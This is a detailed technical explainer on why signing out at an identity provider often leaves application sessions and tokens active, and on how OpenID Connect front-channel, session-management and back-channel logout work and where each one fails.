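# Identity-provider logout and application sessions in federated single sign-on

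## How one sign-in creates several separate sessions

Federated single sign-on lets a person sign in once, at one service, and then use other applications without entering a separate password for each. Universities and companies use it to give staff one account for many systems, and consumer websites use it to let visitors sign in with Google or Facebook. After the shared sign-in, each application opens its own session, a period during which it treats the browser as signed in. Signing out at the central service often leaves those sessions running, which matters to anyone who has to shut out an account quickly, for example because an employee has left or a thief has the password.

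Federated sign-on involves three parties. The identity provider checks who the user is and confirms this to applications. A relying application relies on that confirmation instead of checking a password itself. The user's browser carries many of the messages between them. OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard from the OpenID Foundation, uses the terms "OpenID Provider" and "relying party" for the first two. SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), an older standard still common in universities, uses "service provider" for the application. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the same roles in *Common Federation Requirements*, a chapter of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), and adds that some native applications can do without the browser.

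### A sign-in by authorization code

Suppose an employee opens her company's expenses application and clicks the login link. This starts the authorization code flow, which *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?* (Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues, 2018) describes as the most common OpenID Connect flow for authentication. The application responds with a redirect, which sends the browser to an address at the identity provider. *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) specifies the parameters in that address: an identifier for the application, the address to which the browser should be sent back, the kind of response to return (here, a code) and a list of requested permissions that must include the word "openid".

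The identity provider now checks the browser for its own cookie. If the user has not yet signed in, there is no cookie, so the identity provider asks for the password and any second factor, then sets a cookie containing a unique session identifier. If the user signed in earlier for another application, the browser already has this cookie, and the identity provider may show the user nothing. This shortcut makes the sign-on "single". Once the user has consented to share information, or an administrator has consented in advance, the identity provider redirects the browser back to the application with a short string, the authorization code, in the address.

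The application's server then sends the code directly to the identity provider's server, normally with proof of its identity such as a client secret, and receives the tokens in return. This keeps the tokens out of the browser. One of them is the ID token, a signed statement that identifies the user to this one application. The application checks that the token comes from the expected issuer, names this application as its audience and has not expired, and then reads the user's identifier, called sub. The token may also include a session identifier, sid, which *OpenID Connect Front-Channel Logout 1.0* (Jones, 2022) defines so that later logout messages can specify one session among several.

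The application then sets its own cookie in the browser. According to Shibboleth's *SLOIssues*, a page from the developers of an open-source single sign-on system, most web applications keep data about each active user in memory under a random session number and put that number in the cookie. When the employee opens a page, her browser sends the cookie, and the application looks up the record and returns the page without contacting the identity provider. Ghasemisharif and colleagues write that the browser stays logged in as long as the application's cookie remains valid, unless the application requires single sign-on for every session.

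The expiry time in an ID token limits only how late the application may accept the token when someone is signing in. In the sample token that Sakimura and colleagues give, the expiry falls 1,000 seconds after issue, a little under 17 minutes, but they state that this time has no bearing on how long the authenticated session lasts. In *General-Purpose IdPs* (IdP is short for identity provider), NIST says of all federation protocols that in most cases the application's session will last far longer than the statement that started it.

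SAML reaches the same state in fewer steps. The identity provider signs an XML document called an assertion, and in the usual browser sign-in the browser delivers it to the application, with no code to exchange afterwards. The application verifies the assertion and then usually creates its own session, according to Stanford University's guide for its developers, *How to Log Out From a SAML Application*. An ordinary SAML sign-in produces no access or refresh token, so only the identity provider's session and the application's session remain. Once the application has set its cookie, its session works the same way under either standard.

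### What the sign-in leaves behind

An OpenID Connect sign-in can leave four things in place, and they answer to different parties.

The identity-provider session consists of a record at the identity provider and a matching cookie in the browser. The identity provider can end the session at any time. Normally it ends when the user signs out there or when it reaches a limit the organisation has set. Okta, a commercial identity provider, describes its own sessions as ending in these two ways.

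The application session also consists of a record and a cookie, but the application holds the record, and only the application can delete it. A user can delete the cookie from one browser, but a copy held elsewhere would still work. The session normally ends when the user clicks the application's logout button or when it times out, either after a period without activity (an idle timeout) or after a set time since sign-in (an absolute lifetime). The identity provider can only ask the application to end it. Under NIST's *Session Management*, the identity provider and the application end their sessions independently, as do any two applications that the same user has signed in to.

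An access token is a credential that lets a program call an API on the user's behalf, e.g. to read her calendar. The application's server usually holds the token, which usually remains valid until it expires. In the OpenID Connect specification's sample response, that takes 3,600 seconds. The identity provider may be able to revoke the token early, but this helps only if the API checks whether the token has been revoked.

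A refresh token lasts longer than an access token. The application holds it and presents it to the identity provider to obtain a new access token without a new login. The identity provider must validate the refresh token each time, so it can cut off access by refusing the token. This makes the refresh token the only credential on the application's side that the identity provider can reliably control, but unless the identity provider is instructed to refuse it, the token works until it expires. Many applications request a refresh token with the scope offline_access, which Sakimura and colleagues define as permission to keep obtaining access tokens when the user is not logged in. NIST therefore warns applications not to treat an access token as evidence that the user is present, since both kinds of token could stay valid long after the user has left.

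An employee who opens ten applications in a morning has one identity-provider session, ten application sessions and up to ten tokens of each kind. Intermediaries can add more sessions. Auth0, a login service that companies place between their applications and providers such as Google, keeps its own session layer, so a user can have three layers of session for a single application. In Shibboleth, the software that receives the assertion keeps one session and the application behind it usually keeps another. Shibboleth's *Sessions* describes all of these as largely independent, meaning that any one can exist without the others and the end of one does not imply the end of another.

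NIST defines a session as existing between a service and the software a person is running, and what operates that software makes no difference to the service. An AI agent (software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps on someone's behalf) can hold any of these sessions or tokens, either through a browser it operates or through a program that calls interfaces directly.

### The same sign-in on a clock

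The numbers in this example are invented but ordinary. The employee signs in to the expenses application at 10:00. Its cookie is valid for 24 hours regardless of activity, its access token for one hour, and its refresh token, which the application obtained with offline_access, for 30 days. At 10:30 she signs out on the identity provider's own page. The identity provider ends its session but does not notify the application or revoke the refresh token.

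| | 10:31 | 11:05 | 09:00 next day | 10:05 next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-provider session | ended | ended | ended | ended |
| Application session | works | works | works | expired at 10:00 |
| First access token | works | expired at 11:00 | expired | expired |
| Refresh token | works | works | works | works, for almost 29 more days |

If she opens an application at 10:31 that she has not used that day, it sends her browser to the identity provider, which finds no session and asks for a password. An administrator who tests the logout this way will conclude that it succeeded. But she, or whoever has her laptop, can still file and approve claims in the expenses application, and the access token still gives access to her calendar.

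By 11:05 the access token has expired, so the application's server uses the refresh token to get a new access token, valid until 12:05, without involving the browser or the employee. At nine the next morning, the expenses application still opens without a password. Her first click after ten o'clock sends the browser back to the identity provider, which asks her to log in.

Even then, the application's server can keep fetching her calendar for the rest of the 30 days, and possibly longer. In the sample exchange that Sakimura and colleagues give, the identity provider returns a new refresh token along with the new access token. If a provider does this and restarts the 30 days each time, the access has no fixed end.

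### Leaving the application and coming straight back in

The opposite failure is at least as familiar to users. Suppose that at 10:30 the employee clicks "log out" in the expenses application instead. The application deletes its record and its cookie. A minute later someone opens the application again, and it redirects the browser to the identity provider. Because its own cookie is still valid, the identity provider sends back a new code, and the application opens a new session without anyone typing a password.

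Stanford University considers the logout button misleading and recommends that its developers leave it out, since at best it clears one application's state in one browser. In the university's example, Jane signs in to applications A and B, logs out of A and walks away believing that she has logged out of everything. Eve then sits down at the computer and can use B, which might be a payroll system. Sending Jane's browser to the identity provider's logout page as well would prevent Eve from getting back into A without signing in again, but B would stay open.

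Timeouts have the same problem. NIST notes that when an application's session expires, the identity provider may still have a live session and can use it to issue a new assertion without asking the user for anything. If a bank ends its application sessions after fifteen idle minutes, the browser may just go briefly to the identity provider and return with a new session.

Applications can prevent this. In OpenID Connect, an application can add prompt=login to its request, which asks the identity provider to authenticate the user again, or max_age, which sets the maximum number of seconds since the user last actively authenticated. With max_age, the ID token must also include the time of that authentication so the application can check it. SAML has an equivalent called forced authentication. Few applications seem to have used these options, at least among consumer services. Ghasemisharif and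 colleagues audited 95 popular web and mobile services by hand and found two that consistently required users to authenticate again at the identity provider. The audit dates from 2018, and business applications may well be stricter. One reason for reluctance, according to Stanford, is that forced authentication annoys users and takes away the convenience that led them to adopt single sign-on.

When someone shuts down an account, ending the application sessions first therefore achieves little, because the identity-provider session can still reopen them.

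### Why applications keep sessions of their own

Despite these failures, applications do not check with the identity provider on every request. The most immediate reason is speed, since the flow described above takes two redirects and an exchange between servers, and repeating it for each page and image would make an application very slow. If the check also involved the user, it would be counterproductive, since NIST observes that people who must continually present credentials start to look for workarounds.

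Separate sessions also help availability. An outage at the identity provider blocks new sign-ins, but people who are already signed in can keep working. If every request required a check with the identity provider, an outage would stop all the applications at once. Similarly, under NIST's rules, an application should not end a session merely because it cannot reach the interface from which it fetches a user's attributes.

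Applications also differ in how long a session should last. NIST bases the limits on factors including the nature of the application, the type of device and whether the organisation manages that device. A library catalogue can reasonably keep a reader signed in for a week, but a payroll system should not, so a single time limit set by the identity provider would not suit both. Earlier NIST guidance, *B.6 Session Management*, allowed the identity provider and the application to set separate time limits for reauthentication, with the application's expected to govern in most cases.

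The University of Illinois keeps application sessions separate because a logout that ended them all at once could destroy users' unsaved work in other browser tabs, as it explains in *Shibboleth, Logging out of individual web applications with Shibboleth*. Shibboleth gives the example of a student who is choosing courses in the registration system and opens the library's site to look at some reading. She has learned always to log out when finished, so she clicks the library's logout link. If that link ends every session, she loses her course registration.

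This last argument is a good one for voluntary logout but a weak one in an emergency, when removing an intruder matters more than saving a half-finished form. The arguments about speed and availability apply in both cases, which is probably why the separation has lasted. Fox (2006), in *F2F and SLO*, a message to the Shibboleth developers' mailing list, observed that many applications used the system only to start a session and then maintained their own. He concluded that any mechanism for single logout would have to include a way of notifying those applications.

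## Logout through the browser in OpenID Connect

OpenID Connect has two methods for passing a logout to applications through the user's browser, Front-Channel Logout and Session Management. A third specification, RP-Initiated Logout, covers the step that often comes first, in which an application asks the identity provider to end the provider's own session. All three became final in September 2022, after browsers had begun to restrict the cookies that Front-Channel Logout and Session Management need.

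### Asking the identity provider to end its session

Suppose the employee clicks "log out" in the expenses application, and the developer wants that click to end the identity-provider session as well. *OpenID Connect RP-Initiated Logout 1.0* (Jones, de Medeiros and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure in which the application redirects her browser to the identity provider's logout endpoint. The application normally finds this address under the name end_session_endpoint in the provider's published configuration data. The request travels through the browser because the browser holds the cookie for the identity-provider session. HID Global warns developers in *End Session Endpoint*, a page of its product documentation, that the endpoint is meant to run in the browser and not directly from a back-end service.

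The application should indicate whose session to end by sending the ID token it received at sign-in as the id_token_hint parameter. That token will often have expired, but Jones and colleagues advise identity providers to accept it anyway if the session is current or recent. The application can also name a page for the browser to return to after logout, but the identity provider must not send the browser there unless the address exactly matches one the application has registered.

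The identity provider should then ask the user whether she wants to log out there too. It must ask if the request came without an ID token, or with one that does not match the current session or user. Otherwise any website could sign its visitors out of their identity provider by sending their browsers to the logout endpoint. If she declines, the identity provider keeps its session active and does not notify the other applications.

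If she agrees, the identity provider ends its session and notifies each application she has signed in to, including the expenses application, by the method each one registered. The browser returns to the expenses application only after these notices are finished. The application may delete its own session before redirecting her to the identity provider or wait for the notice. Waiting seems worse, since Jones and colleagues themselves call some of the notification methods unreliable, and a user who declines at the identity provider triggers no notice.

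### Front-channel logout step by step

In front-channel logout, each application provides a web address that logs out any browser that loads it. The identity provider's logout page makes the browser load all these addresses.

The developer first registers the application's logout address, frontchannel_logout_uri, with the identity provider. Jones requires it to have the same domain, port and scheme (http or https) as one of the addresses the application registered for sign-in. The developer can also require every logout request to identify the session being ended.

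The identity provider must keep a list of the applications the user has logged in to. Some providers store this list in a "visited sites" cookie in the user's browser.

At logout, the identity provider builds a page with one iframe for each application on the list. An iframe is a region of a web page that loads another page inside it, and a logout page normally hides them. The browser loads them in parallel. For the expenses application, an address modelled on the example that Jones gives could look like this, with line breaks added for display:

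```
https://expenses.example.com/logout
  ?iss=https%3A%2F%2Flogin.example.net
  &sid=employee-session-42
```

The first line is the registered address. The iss parameter identifies the identity provider, with the colon and slashes encoded, and sid identifies one session. Both are optional, but an identity provider that sends either must send both. The application may compare them with the values in the ID token from sign-in and ignore the request if they differ.

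When the application receives the logout request, it clears everything that keeps the user signed in, including cookies and local storage (browser storage that a page's scripts can read and write). It should also tell the browser not to cache the response, because the browser could otherwise answer the next logout request from its cache without contacting the application. If the application is also an identity provider for other applications, it can return a page with iframes that pass the logout on to them.

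The method is popular with developers because it is easy to implement. In *Front-channel logout that doesn't rely on cookies*, a discussion in the OpenID Connect working group's issue tracker, one contributor explains that the cookies are already present in the front channel, so the logout address only has to delete them. Server-to-server logout requires the application either to keep a record of each session or to share a list of revoked sessions among its servers. Another contributor thinks the main advantage is that the browser can often reach an application when a firewall blocks the identity provider's server.

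### Polling the identity provider from an open page

With Session Management, the application checks for itself whether the user is still signed in at the identity provider, and most of the checking happens inside the browser. The application could instead keep repeating the sign-in request with prompt=none, which tells the identity provider to respond without showing the user anything. *OpenID Connect Session Management 1.0* (de Medeiros, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) describes the network traffic from these constant requests as a problem on mobile devices.

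At sign-in, the identity provider returns a value called session_state, which is a hash of the application's identifier, its web origin, the current login state in the browser and some random text. The application's page then loads two invisible iframes, one from the application and one from the identity provider. At regular intervals (every five seconds in the sample code), the application's iframe sends the application's identifier and the stored session_state to the identity provider's iframe. That iframe can read the identity provider's cookie or storage, so it recomputes the hash and replies "unchanged" if the two hashes match, "changed" if they differ, or "error" if the message is malformed.

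After receiving a "changed" message, the application sends a single prompt=none request. If it receives an ID token for the same user, it stores the new session_state and continues the session. If it receives no token, or one for another user, it must treat the original user as logged out.

This polling can detect a logout within seconds, but only while a page of the application is open. If the employee closes the expenses tab and then signs out at the identity provider, no page is left to poll, and her session stays active at least until someone opens the application again. Even then, the check depends on scripts in the page, so a program that sends requests with a copy of her cookie without running those scripts would never trigger it.

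### Third-party cookies

A cookie is third-party when it belongs to a different site from the one in the address bar. During front-channel logout the address bar shows the identity provider, so the cookies of applications on other sites are third-party. A browser that blocks third-party cookies still loads the iframes but sends their requests without the cookies. The expenses application therefore receives a logout request but cannot use a cookie to match it to a session, and its session cookie stays in the browser. When the employee next opens the application, the browser sends that cookie and she is still signed in.

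The working group knew of the problem before the specification became final. Contributors to *Document possible impacts of disabling third-party cookies on front-channel logout*, another discussion in its issue tracker, reported that their implementations did not work with third-party cookies disabled. One had tested several browsers, found no workaround and recommended that applications also support back-channel logout.

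Session Management fails more visibly. The identity provider's iframe sits inside the application's page, so the identity provider's cookie is third-party. If the browser blocks that cookie, the recomputed hash may never match. The iframe then returns "changed" every time, and the application may try to re-authenticate in an endless loop. The same contributor stopped the loop by testing for blocked cookies and returning "error" instead. This prevents the repeated reloading, but the application still cannot detect whether the user has logged out.

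How often this happens depends on the browser. Google long planned to phase third-party cookies out of Chrome but has not done so. Chavez (2025), in *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*, announced that Chrome would keep its existing setting for these cookies and would not show users a new prompt. Google states in a developer guide that Chrome allows third-party cookies by default where no company policy applies. Incognito mode blocks them. Google had blocked them for a test group of 1% of users, but Lin (2025), in *PSA*, a notice to Chromium developers, announced that Chrome would re-enable them, probably by the end of that year. In July 2026, National Law Review's *THE FUTURE OF ADS PERSONALIZATION* (2026) still described third-party cookies as on by default in Chrome. Microsoft documents the same default for Edge.

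Safari and Firefox block third-party cookies by default, according to Fortune (2024), which drew on the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. This account is second-hand and more than two years old, and the details, including any exceptions, can change between browser versions, so an organisation that relies on front-channel logout should test the versions its staff use.

Chrome's default does not help an application that keeps its sign-in in local storage. *Participate in the origin trial for non-cookie storage access*, by Cho and Chivukula, explains that since version 115 Chrome has separated the storage of embedded pages by the site in the address bar. Google's *Participate in deprecation trial for unpartitioned third-party storage* lists localStorage among the affected types. The application therefore has one store when the user visits it directly and another when the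 identity provider's page embeds it. The logout iframe clears the second store, which is probably empty, and leaves the sign-in in the first. An application can also send a header that instructs the browser to delete the site's data, but according to Google's *Storage Partitioning*, this clears storage within one partition only.

Newer browser features do not solve this problem. The Storage Access API lets an embedded page request its normal cookies, but according to Google's *Storage Access API*, it is reserved for content that the user interacts with, which excludes a hidden iframe. CHIPS gives an embedded page a separate set of cookies for each surrounding site, so the logout iframe would still have the wrong set. Related Website Sets might have helped companies with several domains by letting them declare that those domains belong together, but Google announced in October 2025 that it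 is retiring the feature (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*).

### SameSite cookies

Even when a browser allows third-party cookies, an application's own settings can keep its session cookie out of the iframe. The browser sends a cookie marked SameSite=Lax when the user follows a link from another site to the application, but not when another site loads the application in an iframe. Chrome now treats cookies without a SameSite setting as Lax, so front-channel logout can't reach the session cookie if the developer leaves the setting alone, even when the browser allows third-party cookies. The working group discussed the consequences for logout in 2020, while Chrome was introducing this change, and one contributor observed that the effect was the same as disabling third-party cookies.

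The developer can choose SameSite=None instead, which makes the cookie available in the iframe. But this removes a protection against cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site with that site's cookie attached. In the expenses application, such a request might approve a false claim.

One design described in *Front-channel logout that doesn't rely on cookies* gets around this with two cookies that contain the same random value. The main cookie stays on SameSite=Lax, and the second is set to SameSite=None. The application accepts a request only if both cookies arrive and their values match, so the logout iframe can end the session by deleting the second cookie. A forged request from another site fails because the browser withholds the main cookie. The design still fails in a browser that blocks third-party cookies,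 and anyone who copied both cookies before the logout could continue to use them.

The proposal that opened the discussion would have put a logout token into the iframe's address. This token, the signed message used in back-channel logout, would have let the application identify the session without a cookie. A critic replied that applications would then have to track sessions on their servers, which front-channel logout had let them avoid. The working group put the proposal on hold in April 2020 because it did not plan to write another specification.

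The table combines the effects of browser and cookie settings. It shows whether a logout iframe can reach the application's signed-in state.

| Where the application keeps the sign-in | Chrome, default settings | Browser that blocks third-party cookies | Application on the identity provider's own site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie with SameSite=None | yes | no | yes |
| Cookie with SameSite=Lax or no setting | no | no | yes |
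| Local storage | no | no | yes |

### Framing bans, closed pages and missing replies

Many applications forbid other sites to embed their pages, because an attacker could lay an invisible copy of a page over a harmless one and capture the user's clicks. Jones does not discuss how this ban affects logout. The application declares the ban in a response header, so the server has normally received the logout request, and may have ended the session, before the browser blocks the page. But the blocked page cannot run scripts to clear local storage or load iframes for downstream applications. Developers who use a site-wide ban need to exempt the logout address.

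The iframes also need time to load. If the employee clicks "log out" and shuts her laptop at once, the slower applications may never receive their requests. The same failure can occur if the identity provider sends the browser back to the first application too soon. Jones and colleagues require the provider to finish the notices first, but a provider that uses iframes has no clear way to tell when they are finished. If one application is slow or offline, the provider has to either keep the user waiting or send the browser back before that application's notice is finished.

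The identity provider cannot reliably tell whether an application has logged the user out. Jones defines no message for an application to report success or failure, and browsers prevent a page from reading an iframe from a different origin. The identity provider's page may detect that something has loaded, but this could be an error page.

The application may not know whether the logout worked either. Under the specification, a logout request counts as successful if the user was already logged out. If the browser withholds the cookie, the request can look exactly the same to the application, which may then record a success while the session is still active. Jones recommends that developers add code to detect blocking and, if possible, warn the user that some logouts failed, but leaves the details to the developers. A page that announces "you are now logged out of all applications" is therefore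 weak evidence that the sessions have ended, and so is a log entry at the identity provider showing that it served the page.

### A logout page in the wrong browser

Logout through the browser requires the logout page to open in the browser that holds the cookies, which is often impossible in an emergency. Suppose the employee's laptop is stolen, and an administrator opens the identity provider's logout page on her own computer. The iframes load in her browser and send her cookies, so if she is signed in to the expenses application, the page ends her own session. The employee's cookie on the stolen laptop still works.

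The same thing happens between two browsers on one computer, or between two profiles of one browser. According to Google, Chrome keeps its data in a directory with a subdirectory for each profile, and behaves as if freshly installed when it starts with a new directory. A logout page in one profile cannot access the cookies in another.

Sending the sid of the employee's session from the administrator's page would help only if the application stores a sid with each session record. An application that logs people out by deleting cookies has nothing to look up under that sid. If the application does store these records, it already has the server-side records that back-channel logout requires, and a message from the identity provider's server would be simpler.

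Ending the employee's session from an administration console at the identity provider does not help either. Her browser is not on the identity provider's page at that moment, so it cannot load the iframes. The identity provider could load them when the browser next visits, but the browser may not need to visit while the application's cookie is valid.

An AI agent on a remote machine presents the same problem. If it works through a browser on a rented server, its cookies are on that server, and someone would have to open the logout page in that browser. This requires either the agent's cooperation or control of the machine. An agent that is malfunctioning, or that an intruder has taken over, may not cooperate, and someone who controls the machine can stop the agent directly. If the agent's software sends web requests without running a full browser, even opening the logout page would probably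 not load the iframes. Session Management has the same weakness, because its check runs in scripts on an open page. Neither method is therefore suitable for cutting off an agent remotely.

### Where the method still works

Front-channel logout is most reliable when the applications are on the identity provider's own site. Suppose a university runs its identity provider at login.example.edu and its library system at library.example.edu. Browsers generally treat the two as one site, so the library's cookie is not third-party, the browser sends it even if it is set to SameSite=Lax, and Chrome does not partition the library's local storage. Services that the university rents from vendors on other domains do not have these advantages.

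A company that manages its employees' browsers can also set one Chrome policy to allow third-party cookies everywhere, or another to allow them for chosen addresses. The applications would still have to set SameSite=None on their session cookies, and the policies cover only the browsers the company manages.

Even without such policies, the method can work in Chrome and Edge for applications that use SameSite=None cookies, as long as the user logs out in the browser she has been using. In Stanford's example, Jane walked away from an open payroll session on a shared computer. If she had logged out at the identity provider and waited for the page to finish, the iframe could have closed the session before Eve sat down.

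## Logout from server to server in OpenID Connect

In back-channel logout, the identity provider's server sends a signed message directly to each application's server when a session ends at the provider, and the application deletes the matching session from its own records. Because the message doesn't pass through the browser, blocked cookies and closed tabs don't affect it. This method can also end a session whose browser is on a device the administrator can't reach, such as a stolen laptop or a rented server running an AI agent.

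The back-channel logout specification became final in September 2022, along with the three specifications for logout through the browser. *OpenID Connect Back-Channel Logout 1.0 incorporating errata set 1* (Jones and Bradley, 2023) is the current text, with corrections from December 2023. Jones and Bradley acknowledge that developers can find it harder to end a session without the browser's cookies than to clear a cookie.

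### Registration and the list of applications

The developer of the expenses application registers an address, backchannel_logout_uri, where its server accepts logout messages. The address should use https. *OpenID Connect Back-Channel Logout 1.0* (Jones and Bradley, 2022), a late draft, allows plain http only if the identity provider permits it and the application is of a type that can keep a secret. Early drafts also required the address to share a domain with one of the application's sign-in addresses, as front-channel logout still does. The 2022 draft lists the removal of that requirement among its changes.

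An application receives logout messages only if it has registered an address for them and the identity provider supports the method. The provider indicates support with the backchannel_logout_supported value in its published configuration data. If that value is missing, applications should assume the provider does not support the method.

The identity provider also needs the list of signed-in applications that front-channel logout uses. If it keeps that list in a cookie on the employee's laptop, it cannot read the list when an administrator ends the employee's session from a console, so it cannot determine which applications to contact. To log out absent users, the provider has to store the list on its own servers.

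### What a logout token contains

The message carries a logout token, which has the same format as an ID token: a header, a set of named values called claims, and a signature. The claims for the expenses application might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.net",
  "aud": "expenses-app",
  "sub": "employee-1042",
  "sid": "employee-session-42",
  "iat": 1790000000,
  "exp": 1790000120,
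  "jti": "logout-7f3a",
  "events": {
    "http://schemas.openid.net/event/backchannel-logout": {}
  }
}
```

| Claim | Meaning | Required |
|---|---|---|
| iss | The identity provider that issued the token | yes |
| aud | The application that should act on it | yes |
| sub | The user | at least one of sub and sid |
| sid | One session of that user | at least one of sub and sid |
| iat | Time of issue, in seconds since the start of 1970 | yes |
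| exp | Time after which the application should refuse the token | yes |
| jti | An identifier unique to this token | yes |
| events | A fixed name that marks this as a logout token | yes |

The empty braces after the event name leave room for details of the logout, but Jones and Bradley define none and recommend keeping the braces empty. An application must ignore any additional claims it does not understand.

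Jones and Bradley forbid one claim in logout tokens, the nonce, which ID tokens often include. At sign-in, an application can send a random value as the nonce, and the identity provider copies it into the ID token so that the application can confirm that the token belongs to the sign-in it started. A logout token closely resembles an ID token because it has the same issuer, user and audience, and the provider signs it with the same keys. An attacker who captured one might put it into a forged sign-in response, hoping the application would accept it as an ID token and sign him in as the employee. An application that expects a nonce will reject the logout token because it has none. In the authorization code flow, an application may omit the nonce, but it fetches the ID token directly from the identity provider, which gives an attacker less opportunity to substitute another token.

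A more direct safeguard is to label the token "logout+jwt" in its header. Jones and Bradley recommend the label but do not require it, because a requirement would break most existing systems, which use logout tokens without one. Lodderstedt (2017), in *Comments on OpenID Connect Back-Channel Logout*, would have left any mention of the nonce out of the specification because he thought it only confused readers.

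### One session or all of a user's sessions

Suppose the employee has signed in to the expenses application on her laptop and on her phone. Both sessions have the same sub, because they belong to the same person, but each has its own sid. When she signs out on the laptop, the identity provider can send the laptop session's sid, so the phone stays signed in. If the provider sends a sub without a sid, the application should end every session she has there.

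Now suppose that someone has stolen her password and signed in from a third computer. That session has a third sid.

| The logout token contains | Laptop | Phone | Intruder's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop's sid, with or without sub | ended | works | works |
| sub alone | ended | ended | ended |

An administrator who ends only the session the employee knows about therefore leaves the intruder signed in. In an emergency, sub alone is the better choice, even though it signs the employee out everywhere in that application. For an ordinary logout this would be a nuisance, because an employee who signs out on a laptop doesn't expect to lose a half-written claim on their phone.

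A developer can set backchannel_logout_session_required to require a sid in every logout token. This suits an application that indexes its sessions by sid, but the application must also be able to find all of a user's sessions, or it cannot act on a token that contains only sub. An application that stores only sub cannot single out one of a user's sessions, such as the one on their laptop.

Even a logout token with `sub` alone covers only the application that receives it. If the provider keeps a separate list of applications for each of its sessions, the list for the laptop session will not include a travel-booking site the employee opened only on her phone. To sign her out everywhere, the provider has to combine the lists from all her sessions and send each application its own token.

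### Checking the token and replying

The identity provider sends the token in an HTTP POST, the kind of request a browser makes when it submits a form, under the parameter name logout_token. Jones and Bradley encourage providers to contact all the applications in parallel. The logout address is open to anyone who can reach it, so the application must first establish that the message is genuine. Otherwise a stranger could sign people out at will. The checks run in this order:

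1. If the token is encrypted, the application decrypts it. An application that arranged for encrypted ID tokens should reject an unencrypted logout token.
2. It verifies the signature as it would for an ID token and refuses any token whose header declares that it has no signature.
3. It checks iss, aud, iat and exp.
4. It confirms that the token has a sub, a sid or both, that events contains the logout name, and that there is no nonce.
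5. It may check that it has not recently received a token with the same jti.
6. It may compare iss, sub and sid with the ID tokens from current or recent sessions.

If any check fails, the application rejects the token and replies with status 400, "Bad Request". If all succeed, it finds the session or sessions and clears everything associated with them. If the application is itself an identity provider for other applications, it should send logout messages to them. The application then replies with status 200, "OK". Some web frameworks automatically change an empty 200 reply to 204, "No Content", so providers should also accept 204 as success.

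An application also returns status 400 when it receives a genuine message but fails to carry it out. Jones and Bradley's draft of April 2022 had separate codes, 501 for a failed logout and 504 for when an application had ended its own session but some applications behind it had not, but the final version has neither. An application can add an explanation to a 400 reply, but Jones and Bradley intend it for people who are debugging, not for software to act on. An identity provider's software therefore cannot determine from the status whether its token was faulty or the application's database was down.

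### Two minutes or an hour

Anyone who captures a logout token can send it again. If the token identifies a single session by its sid, resending it does little harm, since that session has already ended. But a token with only a sub would also end any sessions the employee has opened since, so an attacker could keep signing her out by resending it until it expired. Jones and Bradley therefore encourage providers to make logout tokens expire quickly, preferably within two minutes.

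The sample token in the same specification has an exp one hour after its iat, so a developer who copies the example will issue tokens that last thirty times as long as recommended.

The mismatch comes from a late correction. The final text of September 2022 already included the two-minute advice, but Jones and Bradley did not list exp among the claims or ask applications to check it. Michael questioned the omission in *Expiration of Logout Tokens for Back-Channel Logout*, a report to the working group's issue tracker. He was developing a relying application and wrote that he would never accept a token without an expiry time. He would now have to add a setting that let administrators either reject such tokens or accept them for some minutes after issue. The working group agreed with him but at first considered the final text closed to such changes. It then reasoned that the existing advice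 was impossible to follow without exp, so adding the claim could count as a correction. The correction made exp compulsory and added it to the example, set to an hour after iat.

Red Hat's *Backchannel logout token is missing the "exp" claim* records that Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity provider, was still sending logout tokens without the newly required claim. An application built on the Quarkus framework reported an error when it received one.

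The jti check is the other defence against repeated tokens, alongside a short token lifetime. Lodderstedt asked in 2017 which was preferred, but the final version of the specification still makes the check optional and only encourages the short lifetime. The two work well together because an application that receives tokens that expire after two minutes has to remember each jti for only about that long.

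### Unreachable applications and failed deliveries

The identity provider must be able to open a connection to the application to send it a logout message, so an application behind a company firewall cannot receive these messages from a public identity provider. Sign-in does not require such a connection, although a reviewer of an early draft of *Back-Channel Logout 1.0* asked whether every application that uses OpenID Connect already had this limitation. At sign-in, the application's server opens the connection to the provider and the browser carries everything else, so an internal application can sign people in without accepting connections from the internet. Sign-in may therefore work for years before developers discover that the application has never received a logout message.

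*Use case — Back-Channel Logout* explains that go-oidc-provider, a software library for building identity providers, blocks logout messages to private network addresses by default. Without this protection, someone allowed to register an application could enter the address of an internal system and make the provider send requests to it. A company whose applications have private addresses must turn the protection off.

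A reachable application may still be out of service when the logout message arrives. Weeks before the specification was completed, Tesar pointed out in *Back-Channel Logout Request* that it lacked instructions for a provider whose request timed out. He thought a provider could reasonably resend the message, because logout is important, or give up, and he expected providers to differ. The working group discussed this on 22 August 2022 and decided to follow an existing standard for delivering security notices. The OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed Final OpenID Connect Logout Specifications* (2022) dates the revised draft to 25 August, the day before early voting opened.

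Under the rule Jones and Bradley adopted, a provider should not resend a logout message unless it suspects that an earlier attempt failed for a temporary reason, such as a network outage, and it should then wait a while to avoid overwhelming the application. They do not require even one retry, and they set no number of attempts or interval between them, so Tesar's concern about differing behaviour largely stands. Suppose the expenses application is down for ten minutes of maintenance when the employee signs out. One provider tries again after fifteen minutes and ends her session, using a new token if it follows the advice that tokens expire within two minutes. Another gives up after the first timeout, so if the application keeps its sessions in a database, her cookie works again once maintenance ends.

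The single error code makes this worse. If the application's database is briefly unavailable, the application replies 400, as it would to a forged token. A retry would help only in the first case, but the provider can't reliably tell which one occurred.

The application also cannot start a logout from server to server. Lodderstedt suggested letting it request one from the identity provider, because a user may close the tab before the browser delivers a logout request. Jones and Bradley did not add this, so an application that wants to end the identity-provider session still has to send the browser to the identity provider.

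### A lost list and an unverifiable reply

An identity provider can also lose the list of applications it should contact. Many systems keep session records in memory, where a restart erases them and the software may discard old entries when space runs short. With go-oidc-provider, if a record disappears between sign-in and logout, the provider finds no applications for that session and sends nothing. An administrator who watches only for failed deliveries will not notice the problem, because no delivery was attempted. The library writes a special audit log entry when a logout request identifies a session but the provider finds no applications for it, and the entry records whether the operator chose temporary or durable storage. The documentation treats the loss as acceptable with temporary storage and attributes a "best effort" standard to the specification. Jones and Bradley do not use that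 phrase in the specification, and they write that providers need to keep track of these applications.

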